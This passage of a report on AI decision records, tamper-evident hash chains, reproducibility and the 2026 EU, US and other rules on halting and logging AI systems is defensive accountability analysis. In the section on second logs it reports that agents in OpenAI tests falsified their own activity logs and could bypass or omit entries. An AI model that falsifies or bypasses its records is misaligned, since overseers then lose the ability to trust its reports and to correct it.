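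A decision record is a log entry that the system writes as it makes the decision. Investigators may produce a post-hoc explanation months later, using a different version of the model. If a bank updates its model in March and then investigates a refusal from January, an explanation of the current model describes how the bank would treat that application now. The January record contains the score and the cut-off used that day.

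Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to exist before anyone acts on the decision. An objection logged afterwards shows that someone disagreed, but not that they could have changed the outcome. The software in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* similarly logs which step it has chosen, and why, before taking it. In a test on 11 appeals against insurers' refusals to authorise treatment, it decided 91% correctly, compared with 55% and 45% for two common agent designs. Those two designs each made five or six wrong decisions without alerting anyone, while this software sent its errors to a human reviewer. The test suggests that detailed logging need not prevent good decisions, but it can't show that logging improves them, because there were very few cases and the designs differed in several other ways.

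### What goes into a record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight fields for each action an AI agent takes, from what the model proposed to what changed as a result. The table shows similar fields for the baby whose weight was recorded as 70 kg instead of 7 kg. The details are invented, and they assume that nothing stopped the tenfold dose.

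| Field | Entry | What an investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Weight 70 kg, from the admission form, typed at 08:52 | Whether the error was in the data or the model |
| Model and policy version | Dose model 4.2, ward dosing policy 7 | Which version to test, and which rules applied |
| Settings | 10 mg per kg, age check off | Whether somebody had configured the software wrongly |
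| Tool calls | Read the weight and allergies, did not read the age | What the software could have noticed |
| Output | Give 700 mg | What the software recommended, as opposed to what people remember |
| Bounds checked | Maximum 15 mg per kg, so 1,050 mg: passed | Whether the limit failed or never ran |
| Human decision | Nurse 114 approved at 09:14:06, four seconds after the alert appeared | Who approved the dose, and how long they had |
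| Effect | Pump log: 700 mg delivered by 09:40 | Whether the patient received the dose |

An explanation would have pointed to the weight, but the record also shows that the limit relied on it, that somebody had switched off a check that might have caught the error, and that the nurse approved within four seconds. The hospital can question whoever typed the weight, whoever designed the limit and whoever decided how many alerts one nurse should handle.

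The entry for the limit is useful even though the limit did not block anything. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) logs every safety decision around a small language model, including decisions to let a request or an answer through. Without those entries, an investigator could not tell whether a check had passed or had never run. Evidence from earlier steps can also help the system while it is working. When the researchers withheld that evidence from the final check on whether to release an answer, the check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

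Researchers disagree about whether to store the model's own written reasons. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave them out because they vary between models and may contain private information, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, include them as claims to test. Including them seems better, provided the record labels them as the system's own account. An investigator can then compare the stated reason with the inputs and the effect, and learn from any mismatch.

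Incomplete records make it harder to find the cause of an incident. In simulated incidents in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), investigators never found the cause without logs of inputs and outputs. They found it in 37% of cases with partial logs and 79% with complete logs. The log's format also matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched an ordinary text log for the safety check on one destructive command and got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. When the log stored the information in separate fields, the same search returned only the right entry.

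Finance has a long tradition of auditing, but researchers studying AI trading agents have paid little attention to records made at the moment of decision. Ren and colleagues looked for five elements in the studies they reviewed: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the intent and authorisation behind each order, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three.

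### How a hash chain exposes changes

After a death, people may want to alter the record. The software's supplier, for example, would look better if the recommended dose were recorded as 70 mg, because the nurse would then appear to have given ten times the recommended dose.

A hash chain makes such a change visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and each entry's code depends on both the entry and the code before it:

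$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $h_i$ is its code and $H$ is the hash function. A toy function simple enough to work by hand multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Original content | Original code | Code if someone changes entry 2 to 70 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weight: 70 kg | 070 | 070 |
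| 2 | Dose recommended: 700 mg | 190 | 560 |
| 3 | Dose delivered: 700 mg | 030 | 620 |

If the supplier changes only the content of entry 2, anyone who recalculates its code gets 560 instead of the stored 190. If the supplier replaces that code too, the code of entry 3 no longer matches. The toy function makes it easy to find a second text with the same code, since 1,700 mg would give the same code as 700 mg. Nobody knows a practical way to do this for the functions used in real systems, such as SHA-256.

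Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every code from entry 2 onwards. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises and logs agents' actions, can expose a complete rewrite only by comparing the log's latest code with a copy held elsewhere. In the example, a regulator who received the code 030 on the day would notice that the log now ends in 620.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured these gaps by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and missed the one to the last entry, because no later code depended on it. It also missed every attempt to keep two conflicting versions of the log and show each to a different person. Calculating a joint code for each batch of 100 entries exposed the edit to the last entry, and publishing those codes on a public blockchain, which the operator cannot alter, exposed the conflicting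 versions. The team estimates that publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries. It considers a chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

### What the chain cannot show

According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a published code proves that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time and has not changed since, but not that the record was true. The chain would protect the false weight of 70 kg just as well as the correct one.

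A signed log with an intact chain can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log is signed, its chain is intact, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, delivered four such emails from the same account. An auditor who saw only the agent's log would miss the discrepancy. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account.

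A single authenticated exception can disprove the firm's claim that every email was approved. In Zhao's example, one email has a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of approving it. If the server's log is complete, that email broke the firm's policy. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email in the gateway's log with an approval. If the server has lost an hour of its log, the auditor should report that nobody can tell whether emails from that hour were approved, rather than assume either answer.

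The remedy is a second log that the agent cannot write to. Zhao cites an experiment involving 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent's software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged them all. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that agents in tests at OpenAI in July 2026 falsified their own activity logs, and argue that the system watching an agent should write the agent's record.

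For the drug dose, the infusion pump can provide the second log. The hospital should check each log against the other. A recorded dose with no delivery may mean a patient missed treatment, and a delivery with no recorded dose may mean somebody or something bypassed the software.

### Why running the system again may not reproduce the decision

Investigators need a detailed record of the original decision because giving the same system the same case again may produce a different result, even with a simple credit model. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, trained such a model on 5,808 real credit records and then retrained it on 7,745, with the same code and cut-offs. The two versions ranked applicants almost equally well, but they reached different decisions on 23 of 1,937 other applications. One applicant's predicted risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488. The bank's cut-off for refusal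 was 0.55, so the old version refused the application and the new one referred it to a person.

Neither version involves randomness. A bank that kept only the new version could not reproduce the refusal, and an explanation based on it would describe a referral that never took place. With the old version, the bank could reproduce the refusal and test its stated reasons. Han changed three factors one at a time, and each change turned the refusal into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons.

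Language models add a further problem because they usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. On 32 constructed financial cases, a small model running on Han's own computer gave the same decision every time with the temperature at zero. With the default settings, 83% of its runs on a case, on average, matched its most common decision for that case. A larger model on a provider's servers gave a different decision in one of 320 runs even with the temperature at zero. One run is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same decision. The provider may also withdraw the setting, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.

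Providers also replace their models. Han gave the same 32 cases to four releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case, but the later two each matched the first release on only 29. Every changed decision was more cautious, for example "hold" instead of "buy". The new decisions may have been better, but an auditor still could not have recovered the original ones.

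An agent may also look up information that later changes. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes rerunning an agent on live data from rerunning it on the stored answers of each tool, because the two test different things. Ren and colleagues cite the paper's finding that leading models were 50% to 96% repeatable on identical inputs. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), researchers ran an unchanged financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. It met 105 to 123 of 149 criteria per run, and 15 to 28 criteria changed result from one run to the next. In six of the seven runs, it used Amazon's accounts for the wrong period.

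Choosing a system mainly because its decisions are repeatable would be a mistake. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found larger models less consistent than smaller ones on financial tasks, and recommended choosing models partly for consistency, since an audit may come years later. But the small models that Ren and colleagues describe as almost perfectly repeatable were only 20% to 42% accurate. One of Han's systems was perfectly repeatable because it approved all 32 real applications it received, including 12 that the earlier credit model had refused.

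*NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, can rerun the software around a model using the model's recorded answers, so engineers can find out whether that software mishandled an answer. It does not claim that a provider's model will answer the same way again. A bank can archive every version of a credit model it runs itself, but if the model runs on someone else's servers, the record of its answers may be the only evidence left.

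### Flight recorders and trading audit trails

Aircraft flight recorders are valuable as evidence, according to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), because the manufacturer, not the airline, seals them and an independent investigator opens them. Most AI system logs are closer to a logbook written by the crew, which may be honest but requires readers to trust the crew. The paper proposes keeping the agent's log and adding a secure hardware component, made by another company, to confirm what software was running when the log was written.

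Financial markets have a precedent that covers far more decisions. US brokers that keep electronic records must store them where nobody can overwrite them, or keep an audit trail that lets them restore the originals. Trails of individual orders let a regulator reconstruct what a firm ordered, when, and on whose authority. According to Ren and colleagues, this reconstruction works for conventional algorithms partly because their logic is written down and the firm checks its positions against outside records every day. An AI agent's order trail still shows what it ordered, but it doesn't show why, because the agent may have acted on something in its own memory.

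In an invented example, a trading agent reads a false headline that analysts have upgraded the chipmaker NVIDIA. It records that the company's outlook is good and buys shares two days later, and again two days after that. When a loss prompts a review on day nine, the reviewer can use the records to trace the purchases back to the headline, then work forward from it to find both purchases and leave an unrelated bond trade alone. A comparison with the broker's statement also shows that the agent has recorded a holding of 3,000 shares when it owns 2,800.

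No design that Ren and colleagues reviewed records which later decisions relied on which stored belief. Such a record would also be valuable in a hospital. If other software used the baby's weight of 70 kg to calculate doses of three more drugs, correcting the first dose would leave the others wrong. If the system recorded the source of every input, a pharmacist could find all four doses within minutes.

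### Evidence in several hands

The organisation that has to account for a decision may not hold the evidence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot's November 2026 analysis for the privacy association IAPP, describes a typical AI-assisted decision as a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions controlled by different organisations. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents the system retrieved, or the thresholds that turned its answer into a decision. A system may behave differently in autumn than it did when the company tested it in spring, and without these records nobody may be able to establish which version produced a disputed result.

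For the refused loan, the credit agency may hold the data behind the score, a software company the model version, and the bank the cut-off and the loan officer's approval. Each could keep a good log and still be unable to reconstruct the refusal. The bank can prevent this when it buys the system by settling who writes each field of the record, how long they keep it and how the bank can get it. The record also needs a common case number so that an investigator can match the companies' entries. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether a system logs each call to an outside AI component together with the component's version, which would also suit a bank or a hospital.

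A small bank may have little power to make a large provider keep old versions of its system, and many banks may depend on the same provider. Han examined 24 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 in the six states with the most applications. Each year, two systems owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies evaluated between 78% and 90% of the applications that lenders assessed automatically. If the owner of a shared system changed it without keeping the old version, many lenders could lose the ability to reproduce their past decisions at the same time. Han's data show that lenders depend on these systems, but not whether such a loss has occurred. Regulators could reduce the risk by asking the few large providers to archive old versions, which would be more practical than asking every lender to negotiate for this.

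### Privacy, cost and defensive behaviour

Detailed records can enable surveillance. A record showing that a nurse approved a dose in four seconds may reveal an impossible workload, but managers could also use such records to rank nurses by speed. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 88% said the systems affected employees, but only 18% considered the reuse of recorded data a concern.

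Several designs limit what outsiders can read. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry separately, so a hospital can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. *Mandato* (2026) replaces sensitive values with codes that the organisation can later match to the originals. With *aiAuthZ*, an organisation can make old contents permanently unreadable without breaking the chain. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an organisation that deletes whole entries must either keep enough of the old codes to check the chain or accept a date before which nobody can check it. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR depends partly on what the remaining data reveal.

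None of this protects the nurse from the hospital, because the hospital holds the keys. To protect the nurse, the hospital needs a rule on who may read the records and for what purpose, and it must log each time somebody reads them.

Delay and storage are weaker objections. The full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested typically added about 48 millionths of a second and used 512 bytes per entry. One entry in a hundred took up to about 30 thousandths of a second because the system had to close a batch, but that is still short for a valve that must move within five seconds. At 512 bytes per entry, an insulin controller that makes 288 decisions a day would fill about 54 megabytes a year, less than many phone videos. Scans, long documents and everything an agent reads take far more space, but an organisation can store each file once and put only its code in the entries that refer to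 it.

Record-keeping can also change behaviour for the worse. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of the 100 respondents said that employees had resisted or evaded it. One described colleagues who altered data on a large scale to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. A hash chain would expose those alterations, but not a clinician who writes every note with a future lawsuit in mind, or who avoids risky patients because a death would look bad on record. However, 58 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the change positive. The respondents were recruited online and most had no more than five years' experience, so their opinions show that both effects occur but not how common they are.

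Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce the incentive for defensive behaviour by judging the decision rather than its outcome. Reviewers would check whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing. The record would then protect a clinician who took a reasonable risk that turned out badly. This protection depends on reviewers judging the decision by what was known at the time, which may be hard once they know that a patient died.

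### When a record changes nothing

Rosenbacke and colleagues also make the most serious objection to relying on records. They argue that a record with a name on it provides what they call answerability, but that accountability also requires that the record can lead to consequences, such as a penalty, a correction or a change in the organisation.

The objection is right, and better logging does not answer it. The hospital could keep a perfect record of every tenfold dose and never repair the limit. Knight Capital's system sent warnings before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. But without a record, the wrong person is likely to face the consequences. In the baby's case, the hospital might discipline the nurse because she was the last to touch the pump, while the age check that somebody had switched off stays off.

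An organisation can decide beforehand which entries in its records require action and who must take it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a serious harm, or credible signs that the process has failed, should trigger a public review. A hospital could set a lower threshold. For example, if nurses reject three doses in a month because of a wrong weight, the chief pharmacist has to change the limit or explain in writing why not. For AI agents, Rosenbacke and colleagues would add to the record a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless somebody renews it. They also want organisations to publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, which they consider more informative than how many times anyone stopped a system.

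## What the rules require now and who is liable

A record leads to consequences mainly when a regulator can enforce a duty or a court can award damages. As of December 2026, few binding rules require anyone to halt, limit or record a system specifically because it uses AI. The EU's AI Act has the broadest set of such duties, but the relevant ones start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, regulators and victims must rely mostly on older laws about trading, medical devices, pipelines and power grids, and on the rules about who pays for an injury.

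### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act's duties on oversight and logging cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as credit scoring. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law requires an independent body to assess before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives medical devices as an example. The dosing software would normally fall into this group. The gas valve controller would come under Annex III, which lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

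The European Commission (2026) published draft guidelines on this classification in May, and its website gives examples. The Commission's *Essential Services* treats scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, along with pricing for life and health insurance. It excludes loans for trading in securities, the monitoring of existing loans and the handling of health insurance claims. A patient's protection may therefore depend more on who runs the insurance than on what the software does. An AI system that rejected claims the way Cigna's PXDX did could be exempt from the duties if a private insurer used it, but software that helps a public authority decide who gets healthcare benefits is high-risk even when a case handler has the final say.

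In infrastructure, it is harder to tell which AI systems the rules cover. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the term "safety component". AI used only for convenience, efficiency or automation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A gas company's valve controller should still count, even if the company describes it as mere automation, because a wrong command could kill people.

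The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is less clear about systems that advise people. It classes software that detects anomalies in grid data and supports decisions about shutting down parts of the grid as high-risk. It excludes software that detects anomalies for an operator to check, on the grounds that this merely enriches the operator's decision. The same program could fit both descriptions. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, while accepting that its errors could affect grid stability. If the final guidelines keep these examples, a provider will be able to avoid the duties for high-risk systems through the way it describes its software.

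One of the Commission's exclusions covers AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. This gives operators a legal as well as a technical incentive to keep those systems separate. But an operator that did so might also avoid having to log what its AI recommended.

### What the AI Act will demand

The Act is weakest on limiting what a system can do. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, first by designing them out as far as technically feasible and then by controlling those that remain. The maker of the dosing software would have to consider that somebody may type 70 instead of 7, but it wouldn't have to set a maximum dose. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from their interaction with people.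 Providers "may" achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system operating outside "predetermined boundaries", but recitals only help courts interpret a law and create no duties.

Older product law goes further in the EU, where the Medical Device Regulation requires devices that supply substances to patients to have a means of preventing or indicating dangerous amounts. An infusion pump therefore needs some protection against overdoses, whether a nurse or an AI system sets the dose. The regulation does not require this protection to use different data from the dose calculation, and the lack of separate data was the flaw in the case of the baby.

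Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Those people must also be able to interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets neither a trigger nor a maximum time for stopping. A control-room button for the valve that moves within five seconds might seem to comply even if nobody could reach it in time. A regulator could reply that the article also requires effective oversight, which at that speed would need an automatic device.

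Under Article 26, if a deployer such as a hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It does not have to understand the cause first. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. Banks have an easier monitoring duty because they fulfil it by following the governance rules in financial services law.

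A hospital will have to prove that its oversight exists. According to the privacy association IAPP, the evidence is a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The IAPP warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart instead.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. The article has no such list for systems used in loan or drug-dose decisions, so a hospital could arguably comply with a log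 that doesn't show the nurse took four seconds to approve the dose.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. The argument fits the baby's case well because the model did what its designers intended.

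Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions must keep their logs with the other documents that financial services law requires. Six months is short compared with how long disputes take. UnitedHealth had to retrieve some records that were nearly nine years old for the nH Predict lawsuit. A hospital can argue that six months suits the system's purpose, delete the log of a fatal dose in the seventh month and receive the family's claim in the twelfth. Regulators could prevent this by stating that a suitable period must be at least as long as the time people have to sue.

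A large company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to anyone the company harmed.

### A later start

Under the Act, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed them days before that date.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Start now |
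|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring, emergency triage and gas supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties on high-risk systems have been postponed, but some papers still state that they began in August 2026. The mistake is easy to make because that is still the Act's general starting date, and the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu has shown it for Article 19. People may also be unable to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, although Article 86 itself was not.

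Many systems will be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. If a company sells its dosing software to one hospital in July 2028, it can then sell the same version to any number of private hospitals for years without meeting the new requirements. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The hospitals would therefore not have to follow Article 26 for that software either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

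This exemption spares companies from redesigning products they developed under the old rules. But it gives them a reason to launch just before the deadline and then avoid any safety improvement large enough to count as a significant change.

The AI Act's duties on medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well, and the corresponding duties in the Act may then no longer apply. Parliament and the member states have already moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

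The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and to delays with the national authorities that would enforce the Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo is right about the time for the controls discussed here, since the amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. The unchanged wording should also disappoint people who think the Act demands too little, because companies will have 16 more months to prepare for a logging duty that is as vague as before.

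### Standards that are still drafts

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail by translating legal requirements into technical specifications, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law.

Progress has been slow on the standards that matter most for halting AI systems and recording what they do. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, the standard for quality management, as published in 2026, but it lists the standards for risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national members for comment in May, as did *AI Risk Management* (2026). Smith (2026) notes in *Two standards, one architecture* that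 an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by June. Even a finished standard brings no presumption of conformity until the EU formally recognises it, and a June entry in CEN's catalogue, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), showed that EN 18286 had not yet been recognised.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. If they skip the vote, comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version, so a standard could be published with flaws that reviewers had already pointed out.

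The process also raises a question of accountability, because a committee that decides what a hospital's log must contain affects patients, few of whom will know that the committee exists. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

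### Banking guidance with a gap for AI agents

US banks have long followed supervisory guidance on model risk, the danger of bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with a new text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

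The new guidance covers the development, testing, monitoring and governance of models, including AI models, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

The guidance covers a statistical model that scores loan applications, but not an AI agent that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a refusal. It also excludes simple rule-based software, which would include a daily cap on an agent's payments. A bank that follows the guidance exactly would therefore validate its older models carefully but have no direction on its newest systems or the limits that contain them.

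This exemption is only partial. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that banks must still apply their general risk management to the excluded systems, and that the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. But a supervisor then has to show that a practice was unsafe, without a specific text describing what the bank should have done.

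Other changes affect a bank's ability to halt a model. The 2011 guidance called for contingency plans in case a supplier's model became unavailable, and for a review of every model at least once a year. The new guidance drops both expectations. A bank with no fallback will hesitate to switch off a supplier's faulty model because it would have to stop lending.

The agencies have announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The request imposes no duties, and the binding rules on lenders stay in place. A US lender must send notices of the reasons for a refusal, and must generally keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months. That is more than four times the minimum retention period in the EU's AI Act, although the US rule was not written with model versions or settings in mind.

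Canada's Guideline E-23, by contrast, includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and makes no exception for generative AI. The country's banking supervisor finalised it in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks. The supervisor expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one and monitor it until they retire it. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. They would apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their use of AI, and they deal with human oversight, testing, monitoring and changes to a system. Institutions would have a one-year transition period once the guidelines are final.

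The Financial Stability Board's recommendations bind banks only if its members put them into their own rules. Still, its officials warned in May 2026 that firms should not rely on checking individual outputs, which is broadly in line with the approach in Canada and Singapore. Supervisors can hardly hold a bank to account for a whole process if their guidance omits the agents that carry out part of it. An inventory, a named owner and a tested way to switch a system off would be useful whatever the next generation of agents can do, although the American agencies have a reasonable case that detailed guidance on agents would soon be out of date.

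### General duties for power grids and pipelines

There appears to be no binding US federal rule written specifically for AI that controls the power grid, and CISA's guidance is voluntary. General duties apply instead.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards require certified people in the control room for tasks that affect reliability, and automatic load shedding when the frequency falls too far. Operators may not exceed the grid's most critical limits for longer than a set time of at most 30 minutes.

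These duties apply whatever software the operator uses, which avoids the EU's difficulty of deciding which systems are safety components. If an AI system pushed a power line beyond a critical limit, the company would have to show that it brought the line back within the limit in time, and explaining how the model reached its decision would not be a defense.

The standards are less suited to finding out why an AI system acted. They require companies to log security events, such as failed logins, on important control systems and to keep those logs for 90 days. They do not require a record of what an AI system recommended, what data it used or who approved the recommendation. They also apply mainly to the high-voltage grid, not to most of the local networks that supply homes.

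Federal rules require gas pipeline operators to fit a device that relieves or limits pressure if a failure of the pressure control could push a pipeline above its maximum allowable pressure. Operators with control rooms must generally also define their controllers' authority and check once a year that staff could communicate well enough to run the pipeline safely by hand. These rules were written with mechanical faults and human error in mind, but the pressure device works equally well when an AI makes a bad decision about the gas valve.

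### Who pays for an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable, whether or not they were careless, when a defective product causes death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the refused loan applicant would have to use data protection or discrimination law instead.

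Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. That is difficult when the manufacturer holds all the evidence, so the directive helps them in several ways. Once a victim has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

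- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

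The delay to the AI Act weakens one way for victims to establish that a product is defective. A breach of the Act's logging or oversight duties could help them do so, but only once those duties apply to the product. Until August 2028, a patient injured by AI in a medical device will have to point to a breach of other safety law, such as the Medical Device Regulation.

The directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, but not a hospital or utility that only uses a product. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI through its own disclosure rules and a presumption about causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Negligence claims against those who use AI therefore depend on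 each country's law.

National law can make it easier for victims to get compensation. In Germany, the operator of a gas network is generally liable for injuries from escaping gas without proof of fault, so the gas plant's neighbours would not need to know why the AI system opened the valve.

### One injured patient and three possible defendants

Suppose the baby whose weight was recorded as 70 kg survives the tenfold dose with permanent injuries. The hospital is in the EU and bought the software in 2027. The decision record still shows the typed weight, the disabled age check and the four-second approval.

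The parents do not need to prove that the developer was careless. Their best argument is that the design was defective, because a single typing error made the calculation wrong and also stopped the limit from catching it. The log entry for the limit directly supports this. Explaining the model adds little, since it multiplied the weight by the right number of milligrams. The developer will probably reply that its product included an age check and that the hospital turned it off. The configuration history then becomes decisive. If the check was off by default, the developer's reply helps the parents. If the hospital disabled it against clear instructions, the developer has a stronger defence, although the parents can still argue that a safe design would not depend on an optional check.

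The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the family, because under the directive a manufacturer of a defective product remains fully liable even if someone else's act contributed to the injury. The developer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital later.

If the developer no longer has the log, the parents' position is less certain. The duty to disclose covers evidence that the developer has at its disposal, so the developer may argue that it cannot disclose a log it has lawfully deleted. The parents would then have to persuade the court that the case is excessively difficult to prove and that a defect is likely. They could also ask the hospital for the pump's own log, which shows at least how much of the drug the baby received.

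To hold the hospital liable, the parents would usually have to show that it organised the work negligently or that a member of staff for whom it is responsible was negligent. The important evidence is who switched off the age check and why, how many alerts each nurse had to handle, and whether nurses had already rejected doses because of a wrong weight. If the hospital knew of three such cases and did nothing, it would struggle to defend itself. A hospital that substantially modifies the software, for example by retraining the model on its own patients' data, may also become liable as a manufacturer. Changing a setting that the developer provides probably would not make it a manufacturer.

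The claim against the nurse depends on whether a reasonably careful nurse would have refused the dose. An explanation matters most in this claim, and it may count against her. If the screen gave "weight: 70 kg" as the main reason, the parents can argue that the error was in front of her and the baby plainly did not weigh that much. She can use the same record in her defense, because four seconds per alert may show that the hospital gave her no time to read the screen. Without the timing and workload data, a court might see only an ignored warning. In practice the hospital or its insurer often pays for such mistakes, but a finding against her can still affect her career.

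In the United States, the family would sue mainly under state law, and the developer's liability would depend partly on how the FDA had authorized the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state claims over the design of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Makers of devices cleared through the FDA's lighter process generally lack this protection. The hospital and the nurse could face negligence claims either way.

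### Duties by sector

The table sets out the main duties that bind organisations in each sector. A date means that the duty has yet to start.

| Sector | Explain | Halt | Bound | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
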